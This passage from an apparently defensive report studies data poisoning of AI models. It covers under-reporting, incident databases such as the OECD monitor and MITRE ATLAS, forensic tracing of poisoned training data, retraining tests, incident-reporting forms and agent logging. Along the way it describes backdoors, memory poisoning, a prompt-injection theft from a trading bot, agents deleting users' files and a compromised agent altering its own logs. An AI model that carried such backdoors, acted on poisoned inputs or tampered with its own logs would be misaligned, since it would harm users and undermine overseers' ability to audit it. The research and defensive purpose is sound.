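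The argument from costs is therefore fairly strong for a hospital that trains a model on its own records, because anyone who reaches those records can do worse things with them. It is weak for a spam filter that learns from its users, because poisoning may well be the cheapest way to attack it. It is also weak for datasets collected from the web, given Carlini and colleagues' $60 estimate. Cost also matters less to people who aren't trying to make money, such as the organisers of Poison Fountain or a government with a propaganda budget.

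Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others, which they consider at special risk. They expect attacks on models to become more attractive as companies close the easier routes of attack. They recommend digitally signing each training example and its label so that any later change is obvious. This would not have stopped the labellers in the 2022 survey, who could have signed their own false labels. Raff and colleagues foresee that a hostile person might get a job as a labeller, and note that having several people label each item makes sabotage harder.

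### Do victims fail to notice, or fail to tell?

The rival explanation is that poisoning happens more often than anyone reports. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) states that attacks on machine-learning systems are significantly more frequent than many practitioners realise, but it cites only one source for this, and the claim isn't specific to poisoning.

There is better evidence that many companies wouldn't notice an attack. Of the 25 organisations that gave Kumar and colleagues a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The interviewers also found that most security engineers could neither detect nor respond to attacks on these systems. Those interviews are more than six years old, but even specialists still find it hard to spot a well-made backdoor. The headline of MSP Channel's *A third of European organisations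 don't know if they've been hit* suggests that security staff can be just as uncertain about attacks carried out with AI, though this is only an analogy for attacks on AI systems.

A company's own calculations may discourage it from looking for attacks. Raff and colleagues compare an ordinary model with a hardened one that resists attacks but makes more mistakes on normal inputs. Suppose the ordinary model is right on 95% of normal inputs, 1% of all inputs are attacks, and every attack succeeds. Out of 10,000 decisions, it will get 595 wrong: the 100 attacks and 5% of the other 9,900. A hardened model that is equally accurate on attacks and normal inputs is worth using only if it makes fewer errors, so it has to be right more than 94.05% of the time. If attacks make up only 0.01% of inputs, the threshold rises to 94.99%, and almost any loss of accuracy is too much. This example concerns evasion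 and treats all errors as equally costly, but the reasoning about poisoning is similar. A company that believes attacks are rare will spend little on finding them, so it will find few and become more confident that they are rare.

Companies also keep quiet about attacks they have noticed. AVG's former technology chief did not tell Reuters about the waves of bad samples until 2015, two years after they stopped. *Position: Mind the Gap*, a 2024 paper on disclosing AI vulnerabilities, states that its authors knew of no established procedure for reporting AI security incidents, so even a company willing to report an attack may not have known whom to tell.

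Not noticing and not telling would affect the evidence in different ways. The number of public reports depends on both:

share reported = share poisoned × share of victims that notice × share of those that tell

If 2% of companies suffer poisoning, a fifth of those notice it, and half of those that notice report it publicly, then 0.2% of companies will report it. The same share would report it if only 0.2% of companies suffered poisoning and all of them noticed and reported it. Public reports alone are not enough to distinguish these two cases.

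An anonymous survey removes much of the reason for secrecy. If hundreds of companies were hiding poisoning attacks they knew about, we would expect more than two clear descriptions from 139 practitioners. This inference isn't conclusive, because some people may distrust a promise of anonymity and nine of the replies contained almost no information. But it makes secrecy a less likely explanation for the shortage of reports than attacks being rare or going unnoticed.

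A questionnaire cannot count attacks that respondents never noticed. Researchers could, though, ask whether the organisation trains its own models, whether anyone has checked the data for poisoning, and what they found. A company's report that its data has not been poisoned is worth very little unless someone has checked.

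## What incident databases contain and what a search of them finds

Incident databases collect events that somebody has already made public, whereas surveys depend on what respondents remember and are willing to tell. Some of these databases are very large. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 entries at the beginning of December 2026. Few entries in any of them concern data poisoning, and the best-known of those that do fail the three-part test.

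### The main collections

Bieringer and colleagues compared nine collections. The sizes in this table are their figures for July 2026, except for AIAAIC, which they left out.

| Collection | Run by | What it covers | Where entries come from | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | OECD | Harm involving AI, and events that could lead to it | News articles, sorted by language models | More than 16,600 |
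| Huntr | An industry platform | Software flaws | Registered users | More than 2,300 |
| AI Risk Database | MITRE and industry partners | AI security flaws | Registered users | More than 2,000 |
| AI Incident Database | Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit | Alleged harms and near harms | Public submissions, mostly of news reports | More than 1,500 |
| AVID | AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a nonprofit | Ways in which AI fails, with examples | Research papers and media | More than 1,500 |
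| AIAAIC | An independent project | Incidents and controversies over AI, algorithms and automation | Mostly news reports | 1,420 (September 2024) |
| MITRE ATLAS case studies | MITRE | Attacks on AI, both real and staged | Research papers and media | 31 |

The other three are a collection of political deepfakes, a list of language-model weaknesses and the 32 incidents that Grosse and her colleagues gathered.

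The OECD monitor collects news articles grouped by event. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), language models classify each event as an incident, a hazard (something that could plausibly lead to harm) or unrelated. The AI Incident Database depends on a community of contributors and may hold many reports of one incident. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives totals of 5,499 reports and 1,366 incidents for March 2026, so counting each report as an incident would overstate the number of incidents about fourfold.

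AIAAIC stands for "AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies". *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) reports that the database contains 1,009 incidents and 411 issues, and that it also covers job losses, environmental damage and misleading marketing. AIAAIC's definition of an incident, quoted in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), requires that the event "becomes public", so it would exclude a case in which a company found poisoned training data and told nobody.

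The figure of 31 for MITRE looks out of date, since MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) gave 33 case studies in October 2025. The collection has grown since then, partly through a project with industry. Cunningham (2026), who manages research at MITRE, describes the project as adding case studies and other material. Such growth reflects the effort put into collecting cases as well as the number of attacks.

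### Software flaws and the CVE catalogue

Huntr, the AI Risk Database, AVID and MITRE's case studies all link to Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the standard catalogue of software flaws since 1999. Approved organisations give each flaw a number so that a software company, its customers and outside researchers know they are discussing the same one.

CVE works well for AI when the flaw is in a particular product. Pustozerova and colleagues list several flaws in AI agents that have CVE numbers, including one in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. A CVE number can even cover the evasion of a model, as with Proofpoint's email filter in 2019. MITRE explains that the filter left the model's scores in email headers. Researchers collected these scores, used them to build a copy of the model, and studied the copy to find a way to get malicious emails past the real filter. Removing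 the scores from the headers would be an ordinary software fix.

Poisoning is harder to fit in, because the weakness is in how models are trained, not in a particular version of a product, so no update removes it. Somebody could give a number to a particular poisoned dataset, but the number wouldn't show which models had trained on it or whether the poison had worked. Bieringer and colleagues call ordinary and AI vulnerabilities "fundamentally different", which seems too strong for the Proofpoint case but about right for poisoned data.

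A keyword search of CVE for "poisoning" also returns irrelevant entries, because security specialists used the word long before they applied it to AI. In "cache poisoning", for example, an attacker plants false entries in the temporary records that computers use to find websites, and no model is involved.

### Why thousands of entries contain few attacks

Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish safety, protecting people from an AI system, from security, protecting the system from malicious people. Most of the large collections mainly cover safety. The first thousand or so reports in the AI Incident Database were "intentionally broad", and its examples include a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian and a face-recognition system that gets an innocent person arrested, neither of which requires an attacker.

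Recent entries are similar. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers* page, from November 2026, links to cases of AI agents deleting their users' files and of criminals using agents to break into other people's computers. In the break-ins, the attackers used AI as a tool rather than targeting it. One entry does describe an attack on an AI system, but the method was prompt injection, not data poisoning. Somebody reportedly used a message in Morse code to get a trading bot linked to Grok to transfer $200,000 in digital tokens.

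The OECD monitor is even broader. It had nine entries dated 2 December 2026. Six were hazards, including Elon Musk's warning that AI could cause human extinction and the Greek prime minister's advice to students about deepfakes. Two were copyright disputes over training data. The last was a cyberattack in which the attackers used AI. None of the nine was an attack on an AI system, by poisoning or any other means.

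Incident databases are especially likely to miss poisoning because they depend on the press. Both AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database draw mainly on news and trade media, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). A reporter can see a crashed car, or type a question into a chatbot and quote the answer. To report that someone poisoned the chatbot's training data, the reporter needs a source inside the company, and the company needs to have noticed. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of how AI companies handle reports of flaws, found that recorded incidents were mostly about harmful content, while academic researchers concentrated more on technical weaknesses. Part of that difference is probably because harmful content is common, but it would exist even if technical weaknesses were equally common, because only harmful content is visible from outside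 the company.

### The search of November 2023

Tuovinen and Halunen made the most careful attempt to find attacks in these collections. They searched six of them in November 2023. Four cover AI: AIAAIC, the AI Incident Database, AVID, and a map of AI cases called Where in the World is AI? The other two are general security databases: the US government's catalogue of software flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, and EuRepoC, a European repository of cyber incidents.

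The researchers used different methods for different collections. Every entry in AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database was supposed to involve AI or something like it, so they searched those two for words suggesting malice, such as "adversarial", "attack", "breach", "exploit" and "hack". They searched the general security databases, where malice could be assumed, for words suggesting AI, such as "model", "poison" and "prompt". They read all of AVID because it was small, and every case on the map except those marked as helpful uses of AI. They then judged every candidate by hand against their four criteria.

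Six incidents met all four criteria. Another 27 fully met three and partly met the other. Most of these 27 were demonstrations by people without hostile intent, and the rest included real attacks in which the harm was unclear or AI played only a small part. Eight more incidents might have been relevant, but their entries gave too little information to tell, in some cases because the only source was a paywalled news article.

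| Incident | Harm | Type of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Trolls provoked Microsoft's chatbot Tay | Twitter users saw hate speech | Data poisoning, though this is disputed |
| People slightly altered posts to get them past Facebook's filters | Users saw COVID-19 disinformation | Evasion |
| People uploaded many versions of a suicide video to TikTok | Users saw traumatising content | Evasion |
| Fraudsters deceived face recognition in a Chinese tax system | $77 million in fraudulent invoices | Evasion |
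| Twitter users gave new instructions to a bot run by remoteli.io | The bot behaved in ways its owner didn't intend | Prompt injection |
| Someone replaced a PyTorch package | Unknown number of downloads of malicious software | Malware |

Around that time, AIAAIC had about 1,400 entries, the AI Incident Database 650 and AVID fewer than 50. Six incidents among those 2,100 entries would be one in 350, and only one of the six, Tay, was a case of poisoning.

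AVID was in poor condition, although it had looked like the most promising place to search because it was the only one of the four AI collections devoted to vulnerabilities. It was supposed to keep general vulnerabilities separate from reports of particular examples, but many examples were filed as vulnerabilities, and sometimes the same text was filed as both. One entry had only placeholder text instead of details, and another had details of a completely different case, apparently pasted in by mistake. The entries ranged from ChatGPT ignoring a user's instructions about word choice to a deepfake video of Ukraine's president, which was a misuse of AI but not a failure of it. AVID has since grown to more than 30 times its size at the time of the search, so these faults may not be typical of it now.

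Tuovinen and Halunen offer four possible explanations for finding so little. People may rarely exploit weaknesses in AI. Victims may keep quiet to protect their reputations. Reports may exist outside these databases, such as in the private records of security companies. Or the search may have missed relevant cases in the databases because the descriptions used other words. They had no evidence to choose between these explanations and assumed that each was partly true.

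The 2013 attack on Microsoft's antivirus software suggests that the last two matter. It is the best-documented case of something like data poisoning, and two Microsoft employees described it at a conference the same year, so secrecy can't explain its absence from the six. Either the databases didn't include it, the search missed it, or Tuovinen and Halunen saw it and judged that it didn't fully meet their criteria. Their example search terms for AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database don't include "poison", so they might not have read an entry that described poisoning without using a more general word such as "attack".

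A search of the two general security databases found no relevant cases. Tuovinen and Halunen suggest that security specialists may not recognise some AI weaknesses as vulnerabilities, and so don't record them there.

### What the word "poisoning" finds now

Three years later there are many more entries, and some have "data poisoning" in their titles. Several of these are from China. The OECD's *AI Data Poisoning via GEO Manipulates Recommendations and Misleads Consumers in China* (2026) is about marketing firms that write web pages to get chatbots to recommend certain products, some of them fictitious. This is called generative engine optimisation (GEO). According to the summary, the firms poison training data, but the explanation below it also mentions AI-generated search results. If the chatbots found the pages by searching, this was retrieval poisoning.

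The OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), which followed a month later, describes a "covert industry chain" that supposedly puts false data and backdoors into large models. The OECD labels it an incident, although the summary doesn't name a model, an attacker or a date. It may be based on a real investigation, but as it stands it is an allegation.

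The OECD's monitor also includes the false story of Donald Trump's death from rabies, under the title *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026). The monitor's software listed the cause as "poisoned training or input data", but whether this was data poisoning depends on which of the two it was.

The software's output can also be contradictory. In the OECD's *Malicious AI Agent Supply Chain Attack Exploits MCP Server Lookalikes* (2026), the summary describes an attack, observed over four months, in which imitations of the programs that connect AI agents to other services stole data. The explanation below it states that the article reports no actual incident and classes the event as a hazard. A count of incidents alone would omit this attack, which apparently happened, and include the unnamed Chinese one.

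The AI Incident Database traces the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which has turned up in scientific papers, to a suspected fault in AI training data. If that is correct, bad data entered training and affected models that people were using, which meets two parts of the test. The case lacks a hostile act, since the phrase seems to have got into the data by accident. The database also holds Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), a news report about a demonstration.

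MITRE marks this last distinction by labelling each case study an "incident" or an "exercise". Of the case studies numbered 1 to 16, five are incidents and eleven are exercises. PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces MITRE's data, lists two incidents under training-data poisoning, Tay and the ransomware variants on VirusTotal. The other three of the five incidents are the Chinese tax fraud, the PyTorch package and a security lapse at Clearview AI, a face-recognition company.

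The labels are useful but not always reliable. In the Clearview case, researchers found that anyone could register for access to the company's private code and use it to reach stored videos and passwords. MITRE notes that someone with access to the training data could have made the model misidentify people, but doesn't report that anybody did. By this report's definitions, that was a vulnerability. In one of the "exercises", however, a man actually disrupted a public mathematics website. He got it to reveal its secret key and then made it stop responding, and told the operators afterwards.

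EC-Council (2026), a company that trains security staff, left out the distinction in August 2026 when it described the collection as 57 "real-world" case studies, which a reader could easily take to mean 57 crimes.

| Entry | Collection | Result under the three-part test |
|---|---|---|
| Tay | MITRE, AI Incident Database, AVID | Disputed: entry into training not shown |
| Ransomware variants on VirusTotal | MITRE, AVID | Attempt at most |
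| PoisonGPT | MITRE, AI Incident Database | Demonstration, by editing a model |
| "Vegetative electron microscopy" | AI Incident Database | Apparently an accident |
| Trump's death from rabies | OECD monitor | Retrieval poisoning |
| Chinese marketing firms | OECD monitor | Attempt, or retrieval poisoning |
| Chinese "industry chain" | OECD monitor | Allegation with no named model |
| Imitation agent software | OECD monitor | Malicious software; no training data involved |

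None of the eight entries is a confirmed incident. A complete search would find more entries, and one of them might be confirmed. But these are the kinds of entry that someone looking for poisoning will find, and the word "poisoning" in a title is clearly a poor guide to what happened.

### A larger count that leaves poisoning out

The largest recent analysis is *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026). OWASP, a software security nonprofit, publishes a list of the ten most important risks to applications built on language models, and practitioners vote on the order. Lambros and Wilson, who help run the project, checked whether the vote agreed with the record of incidents.

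The team gathered 7,714 records and had three language models assign each to one of 20 kinds of risk, or to none. This produced 6,639 usable labels. A human reviewer then checked 1,200 records, and the team used these checks to estimate how often the labels were wrong and to correct the counts.

About 95% of the records (6,297) came from CVE and two similar catalogues. These records describe flaws and the updates that fix them, not incidents in the sense used here. Only 342 records came from AIAAIC. The language models also put 2,394 records, more than a third, outside all 20 categories, in many cases because the records had nothing to do with language models.

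The team couldn't estimate how many real cases of data and model poisoning the labelling had missed, because nearly all the records in this category came from one type of source and there was nothing to check them against. Labels for a related category, attacks on the document stores that chatbots search, were right only 13% of the time, partly because the language models confused these attacks with poisoning.

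Lambros and Wilson therefore ignored the incident data for poisoning and used only the vote of about 29 practitioners, which put poisoning in the upper half of the list. That is a reasonable way to rank a risk nobody can count. But poisoning's position doesn't reflect the thousands of incidents OWASP now checks its list against, though someone who hears about that check may assume it does.

The rankings of other risks also depend heavily on the source. Misinformation came second in the incident data but thirteenth in the vote, largely because AIAAIC has so many news stories about deepfakes. Prompt injection came first in the vote but twelfth in the data. Lambros and Wilson think this is because companies defend against it and successful attacks are rarer. Another reason may be that successful attacks seldom get a CVE number or a news story.

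### What a count can support

A single well-documented entry is enough to show that a type of attack is possible outside the laboratory. MITRE grades attack techniques on this principle. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a realistic exercise, and "realized" if a hostile actor has used it in a real incident. Because one incident is enough for the highest grade, the grade doesn't show how often the attack happens. Databases are also a good source of leads, since an entry usually links to articles that name a company an investigator could contact.

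These databases are not enough to calculate an incident rate, which is the number of incidents over a stated period divided by the number of systems that could have had one. None of them records the number of systems. If a database gained three confirmed cases of poisoning in a year, the rate of reported cases would be 0.03% a year with 10,000 systems at risk, or 0.3% with 1,000. The true rate would be higher if victims missed some attacks or did not disclose them.

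Trends in incident counts are not much more reliable. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* counted 14,530 entries in the OECD monitor in spring 2026, and by December there were a third more. But the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all news about AI, so much of the increase may come from the growing number of articles about AI.

*A pragmatic classification framework* argues that a database that overcounts some harms probably still gives a reasonable lower bound, because so many harms go unreported. This is plausible for deepfakes, which anyone can see. For poisoning, somebody has to check the entries first, because a search that returns eight entries and no confirmed incidents doesn't show that at least eight incidents occurred.

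Combining the databases makes the problem worse, because they copy from one another. MITRE's record of Tay cites the entries in the AI Incident Database and AVID, so three entries describe one event. The copying also rules out a method that ecologists use to estimate how many animals they haven't seen. If one database had 10 cases of poisoning, another had 8, and 4 were in both, the estimated total would be 10 × 8 / 4 = 20. The two databases would have 14 different cases between them, so about six would be missing from both. The method works only if the databases collect their cases independently. If the second had copied all 8 of its cases from the first, the formula would give a total of 10 and suggest that nothing was missing, even if companies had kept many attacks secret.

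## How to investigate and record a suspected case

Even a model's developer may no longer know exactly what data it was trained on, so investigating suspected poisoning depends heavily on what the developer saved months or years before anyone complained.

### What a developer needs to keep

ETSI's *EN 304 223* (2025), a European AI security standard, warns that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". It requires them to document where their public training data came from, how they obtained it and how the model uses it. It also recommends recording at least each web page's URL and the date and time of the download. A developer who hears about a poisoned page can then check whether it was in the training data.

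An address and a date may not be enough to establish what the developer downloaded, because a page can change between two visits. Carlini and colleagues showed that someone can also take over an expired address and put different content there. The developer therefore needs a copy of what it downloaded, or at least a cryptographic hash of it. A common type of hash takes up 32 bytes, so the hashes of a billion pages would fit into 32 gigabytes. A hash can confirm that a copy found elsewhere is identical, but it can't be used to recover a lost page.

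The model learns only from what gets through the developer's filters, so the developer also needs a list of the documents that passed and the order in which training used them. Other useful evidence includes:

- copies of the model saved at several points during training, with their hashes
- logs of who could change the data, the code and the model, and who did
- a history of changes to the system prompt, which ETSI also recommends
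- the documents that a chatbot retrieved for each answer, as they were at the time

If an insider may be responsible, the logs have to be somewhere that person can't edit them.

### Simpler explanations first

Suppose a company's support chatbot tells a customer to email her password to an unfamiliar address. Her question is ordinary except that it mentions a product called Larkfield.

The investigator should first save the conversation, the exact version of the model, the system prompt and any retrieved documents, before a colleague tries to fix the problem. The investigator should then ask the question many more times, because a chatbot's answers vary. If it gives the bad answer one time in ten, 20 attempts have a 12% chance of missing it, while 44 attempts have a 1% chance. The investigator should also replace "Larkfield" with other product names to see whether the word matters. This takes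 little effort, and the customer could do it herself as long as the company hasn't changed the model.

The investigator then switches off search, clears the saved memories and asks the same question again, as in the tests that separate training from retrieval. If the bad answer disappears, it likely came from a help page or a saved note. If it remains, somebody may have tampered with the system. Comparing the running model's hash with the approved version's would reveal an altered file, and the change history would show a new system prompt. These checks might take a few hours, but only the company can do most of them.

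The chatbot may also have made an ordinary mistake. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) point out in *Poison Forensics* that a model can misclassify an input because of low accuracy or evasion, without any poisoned data. If the chatbot asks for passwords in answers about many products, a general fault is more likely than a backdoor. If an older version of the model makes the same mistake, and its training ended before the company collected the suspect data, that data can't have been the original cause.

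### Tracing the behaviour to training data

If poisoning is still a serious possibility after these checks, the investigator has to find the training examples that caused the behaviour. Testing examples one at a time seldom works, because an attack normally depends on many poisoned examples and removing any one changes little. Shan and colleagues therefore look for groups of examples instead.

To estimate how each training example affected the model, their program first calculates how the parameters in the model's last layer would shift if the model had to treat every answer to that example as equally likely. It then splits the examples into two groups with different effects and further trains a copy of the model to forget one group. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original was, the program discards that group as innocent. It splits the remaining examples again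 and repeats the process until it finds no more innocent groups.

Removing innocent data makes the poison a larger share of what is left, so the wrong answer should become more likely. In one test on images, the average results correspond to about 91% confidence in the wrong answer before any forgetting, 98% after the copy forgot an innocent group, and 0.1% after it forgot the poisoned one.

The team tested nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 wrong classifications for each. Of the examples the program flagged, 98.4% to 99.8% were poisoned (its precision), and it found 96.8% to 99.9% of the poisoned examples (its recall). A search on one graphics processor took from 2 minutes for 762 photographs to 209 minutes for 2.6 million.

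Other methods did much worse. One that scores each example separately had less than 69% precision and recall on a small image dataset. On a larger dataset, it had not finished after 15 days on four processors. One of the four existing defences the team adapted worked well against simple backdoors in image classifiers, but on a backdoored malware detector, only 2.1% of the examples it flagged were poisoned.

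An attacker who knows about the program can try to make the poison resemble clean data. When the team tried this with a face-recognition model, the attack's success rate fell from 99.5% to 28%, and the program's precision was still 96%. This is encouraging, but a later attacker may find a better way to disguise the poison.

High precision matters because a false alarm could lead to a false accusation. In the test with 50,000 small images, 5,000 of them poisoned, the program's accuracy implies that it would find about 4,945 poisoned images and wrongly flag about 25 clean ones. A few flagged examples are therefore not enough reason to accuse a supplier. Several thousand from the same supplier would be stronger evidence, but an investigator can notice this only if the developer recorded where each example came from.

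These tests covered only image and malware classifiers, and in the main backdoor tests a tenth of the training data was poisoned. The program also needs the model, all of its training data and the exact input that caused the failure, so in practice the developer has to run the program or give a trusted outsider access to all three.

Later researchers have adapted the idea to language models. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a test with 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 5% of them poisoned so that a trigger changed the sentiment of the model's replies. Methods based on the model's parameters did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar. The paper reports nearly 100% precision for a new method that instead uses the model's internal representations of the text.

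*Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) introduces CodeTracer for investigating code-completion models. It extracts a "fingerprint" from the malicious code a model generated, then narrows the search to fine-tuning examples with similar wording and structure. This is a sensible way to narrow down a large dataset, but it would probably fail against poison that doesn't resemble the behaviour it causes, such as the number strings used in subliminal learning.

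Tracing is harder still in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model on their own data and send in only the resulting changes. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents FLForensics, a method that looks for the malicious participants instead of the poisoned examples.

None of these tests involved the pretraining data of a large language model. The largest model in the 250-document study trained on 260 billion tokens, which would be 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each. A tracing program that found all 250 poisoned documents but wrongly flagged one clean document in 100,000 would produce about 2,600 false alarms, so only 9% of the flagged documents would be poisoned. A person could read all 2,850 flagged documents but might not recognise subtle poison.

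### Retraining without the suspect data

The most direct test is to retrain the model without the suspect documents. This test also needs a comparison model, trained with the same number of randomly chosen documents removed instead, because any change to the data can slightly alter a model's behaviour. If the Larkfield answer disappears only when the suspect documents are removed, and a second attempt gives the same result, those documents almost certainly caused the answer.

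The cost of retraining depends mainly on the size of the model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. If a processor performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, retraining a model with 13 billion parameters once on 260 billion tokens would cost about $28,000. For a model with 520 billion parameters and 11 trillion tokens, it would cost about $48 million. Training the comparison model as well would double the cost.

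If the suspect documents entered during fine-tuning, the developer needs to repeat only that stage. For pretraining, restarting from a saved copy of the model or testing a small model takes less compute than repeating the whole run. A small model is a reasonable substitute when testing for a simple backdoor, since 250 documents were enough to implant one in every size of model that Souly and colleagues tried. However, the large model may have learned the behaviour even if the small one doesn't.

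### Was it deliberate?

A successful retraining test shows that the documents caused the behaviour, but not that anyone intended it. They might contain an honest mistake, such as a mistyped email address on an old support page.

Evidence of intent has to come from the documents and the people who supplied them. If 200 pages on newly registered websites all pair "Larkfield" with the same address, and someone at that address is collecting passwords, an innocent explanation is very unlikely. In Microsoft's antivirus case, someone had inserted fragments of malware signatures into clean files, which is hard to do by accident. The investigator may need help from website hosts, data suppliers or the police to find out who was responsible, but can confirm a case without knowing who it was.

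Pustozerova and colleagues note that courts have their own requirements for evidence. An investigator who might need to go to court should record who handled each file and calculate its hash at the start, so that others can later check that nobody has altered it.

| Step | Who can do it | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the failure | Anyone with access to the same version | Minutes or hours |
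| Rule out retrieval, tampering and ordinary error | Outsiders in part; the operator has the logs and old versions | Hours or days of staff time |
| Trace the behaviour to data | The developer, or a trusted outsider with full access | 2 to 209 minutes on one processor for the classifiers tested; unknown for large language models |
| Retrain without the suspect data | The developer | From very little for a small fine-tuned model to tens of millions of dollars |
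| Look for intent | The developer, with data suppliers, website hosts or police | Mostly staff time, perhaps months |

### A common form for incidents

An investigator's findings are more useful to others if everyone records the same kinds of facts. Bieringer and colleagues designed a form for this purpose. Starting in mid-2024, they called twelve experts in fields such as security, AI governance and market oversight, and spent 30 to 60 minutes asking each what a report should contain. They relied on a usability research finding that about ten people are enough to bring out the important ideas. They compared the answers with existing databases and research. Two of the team then tried the form on 16 incidents and revised it.

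The vulnerability part of the form describes the model, its intended use, the origin of its data, parameters and code, and the type of attack. The incident part records the stage of the system's life, who had access to what, which protections were in place, the attacker's intent and the resulting harm. If several companies trained on the same poisoned dataset, each could file its own incident report and link it to one description of the dataset.

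For a poisoning case, the fields on data origin and access matter most. Only two of the twelve experts suggested recording the supply chain and only one suggested access rights, while half asked for the attacker's intent. The team was right to include the origin and access fields anyway.

The form still doesn't suit poisoning well, for two reasons. It has a field for the stage of the system's life when the incident occurred, but an attacker may poison the data during development and do the damage after release. It also has no separate field for how the data was shown to have caused the behaviour. A reporter can put this under "comments", but a database would be more useful if reporters had to state whether anyone had found the poison in the training data, traced the failure to it or retrained the model without it.

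Three of the team tried the form on five incidents. Their agreement averaged 0.71 on the Jaccard index, with a range of 0.65 to 0.78. The index is the number of tags two people share divided by the number of different tags they used between them, so two people who used ten different tags and shared seven would score 0.7.

That is good agreement for such an open-ended form, but five incidents is a small sample, and people who helped design a form will probably agree more than strangers would. The team also had ChatGPT fill in the form for cases from the AI Incident Database. Its agreement with the human coders was only about 0.55, which in the example above would mean sharing six tags instead of seven (6/11). The team therefore recommends using language models only to assist people, though newer models may do better.

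Some early readers found the form bureaucratic and said it asked for facts that a reporter might not know or a company might not want to share. Bieringer and colleagues reply that people can leave fields out and that nobody has yet settled which ones should be compulsory. If companies may omit the origin of their training data, many probably will, and their reports will be of little use for confirming poisoning.

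### The ETSI standard

According to Bieringer and colleagues, their form was selected in late 2025 as the basis for an ETSI reporting standard, which ETSI has planned in three parts. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) sets out a decentralised system in which organisations can publish details of their own incident collections. It acknowledges that people working on AI safety and AI security need different information.

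ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) sets out a general incident record, drawing mainly on the OECD's work. Only eight of the record's 30 fields are compulsory, including a title, a description, the severity and the type of harm. The name of the AI product, the date, the link to training data and the steps for reproducing the incident are optional, so a report of poisoning could satisfy the standard without identifying the model.

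There is also an optional field for intent, but it covers incidents linked to an AI system in an "unintended or wrongful" way. That could include both accidents and attacks, so searching for reports with the field filled in would not separate the two.

*When it comes to AI incidents*, an article on the OECD's AI website by collaborators of Bieringer, explains why security specialists need more than the general record. They also need to know how an attacker could cause the harm again and how many people already know the method. A public warning mainly helps defenders when the method is widely known, but a little-known method is usually kept secret until affected companies have fixed the weakness. The article suggests extra fields for security incidents and a clear way to reclassify a case that first looked like an accident. Poisoning cases will often need reclassifying because the first sign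 is usually just a wrong answer.

Part 3, the "Security Container", is the natural place for these extra fields and for the form by Bieringer and colleagues. ETSI's committee page, *TC SAI*, shows Parts 1 and 2 but not Part 3, although it displays only four documents.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are drafting another reporting framework. A presentation from NIST, the US standards institute, lists 36 data elements in the draft, more of them about harm than about any other topic, and describes the framework as complementing security formats such as CVE.

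### Records for agents

The form by Bieringer and colleagues doesn't cover AI agents, which may take hundreds of steps between receiving a request and causing harm. Pustozerova and colleagues drew up a list of what a report on an agent would need:

- **Memory:** everything the agent read and wrote, with the source and version of each document, or a full copy if there is no version number
- **Tools:** the tools it could use, those it did use, the exact instructions it sent them and the replies
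- **Delegation:** who or what gave the first instruction, and every person or agent that passed it on
- **Autonomy:** what the agent was allowed to do without approval, and what it actually did
- **Messages:** its exchanges with users and other agents, and the reasoning it wrote down along the way

The order of events is essential. Suppose the assistant in Forcepoint's example saves its false note about the travel firm on 1 January and sends the user's money to that firm on 1 August. The August log would show that the assistant relied on its own memory and used its payment tool correctly, so an investigator with only that log might blame a faulty model. The January log would show which page the note came from.

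That log may no longer exist. European law requires certain logs to be kept for at least six months, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this period may end before anyone notices a slow-building attack. In the example, an operator that kept logs for exactly six months would have deleted that log a month before the theft. The law also doesn't specify that logs must include memory writes, tool calls or delegation.

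Keeping everything forever would be expensive and bad for users' privacy. One compromise would be to keep the record of each memory write until some time after the memory is deleted, while deleting most other logs sooner. This would be fairly cheap, because an assistant probably saves far fewer notes than it reads pages. Training data needs to be kept much longer, because a developer may collect a page years before anyone uses the trigger.

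Detailed logs also create risks. A compromised agent might alter its own log, so Pustozerova and colleagues want logs that nobody can change without leaving a trace. An attacker might also cause an incident to force a company to reveal secrets in its report, so they distinguish the evidence a company stores from the smaller part it discloses. Their list of evidence includes the tokens that agents use to log in to other services. Anyone who stole a log containing the full tokens could impersonate the agent, so it would be safer to record only an identifier for each token.

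### Filling in the form for Tay

This table contains the main fields from the form by Bieringer and colleagues, filled in from public accounts of Tay to show how much of such a form outsiders can complete.

| Field | What the public accounts support | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 23 March 2016; offline within a day | Nothing important |
| Model | A chatbot called Tay | Version, design and parameters |
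| Intended use | Entertainment for Americans aged 18 to 24 | Nothing important |
| Origin of data | – | The datasets, and whether users' messages joined them |
| Origin of code | Perhaps an old chatbot library, for the repeat function | Confirmation from Microsoft |
| Stage | In operation | Whether Tay was also training at the time |
| Access | Twitter users could send it messages | Whether those messages could change the model |
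| Attack | Users drew out abuse, often with the repeat function | Whether they also poisoned training data |
| Was only the model the target? | – | Depends on whether the repeat function was ordinary code |
| Intent | Yes: Microsoft described a coordinated attack | Names of those responsible |
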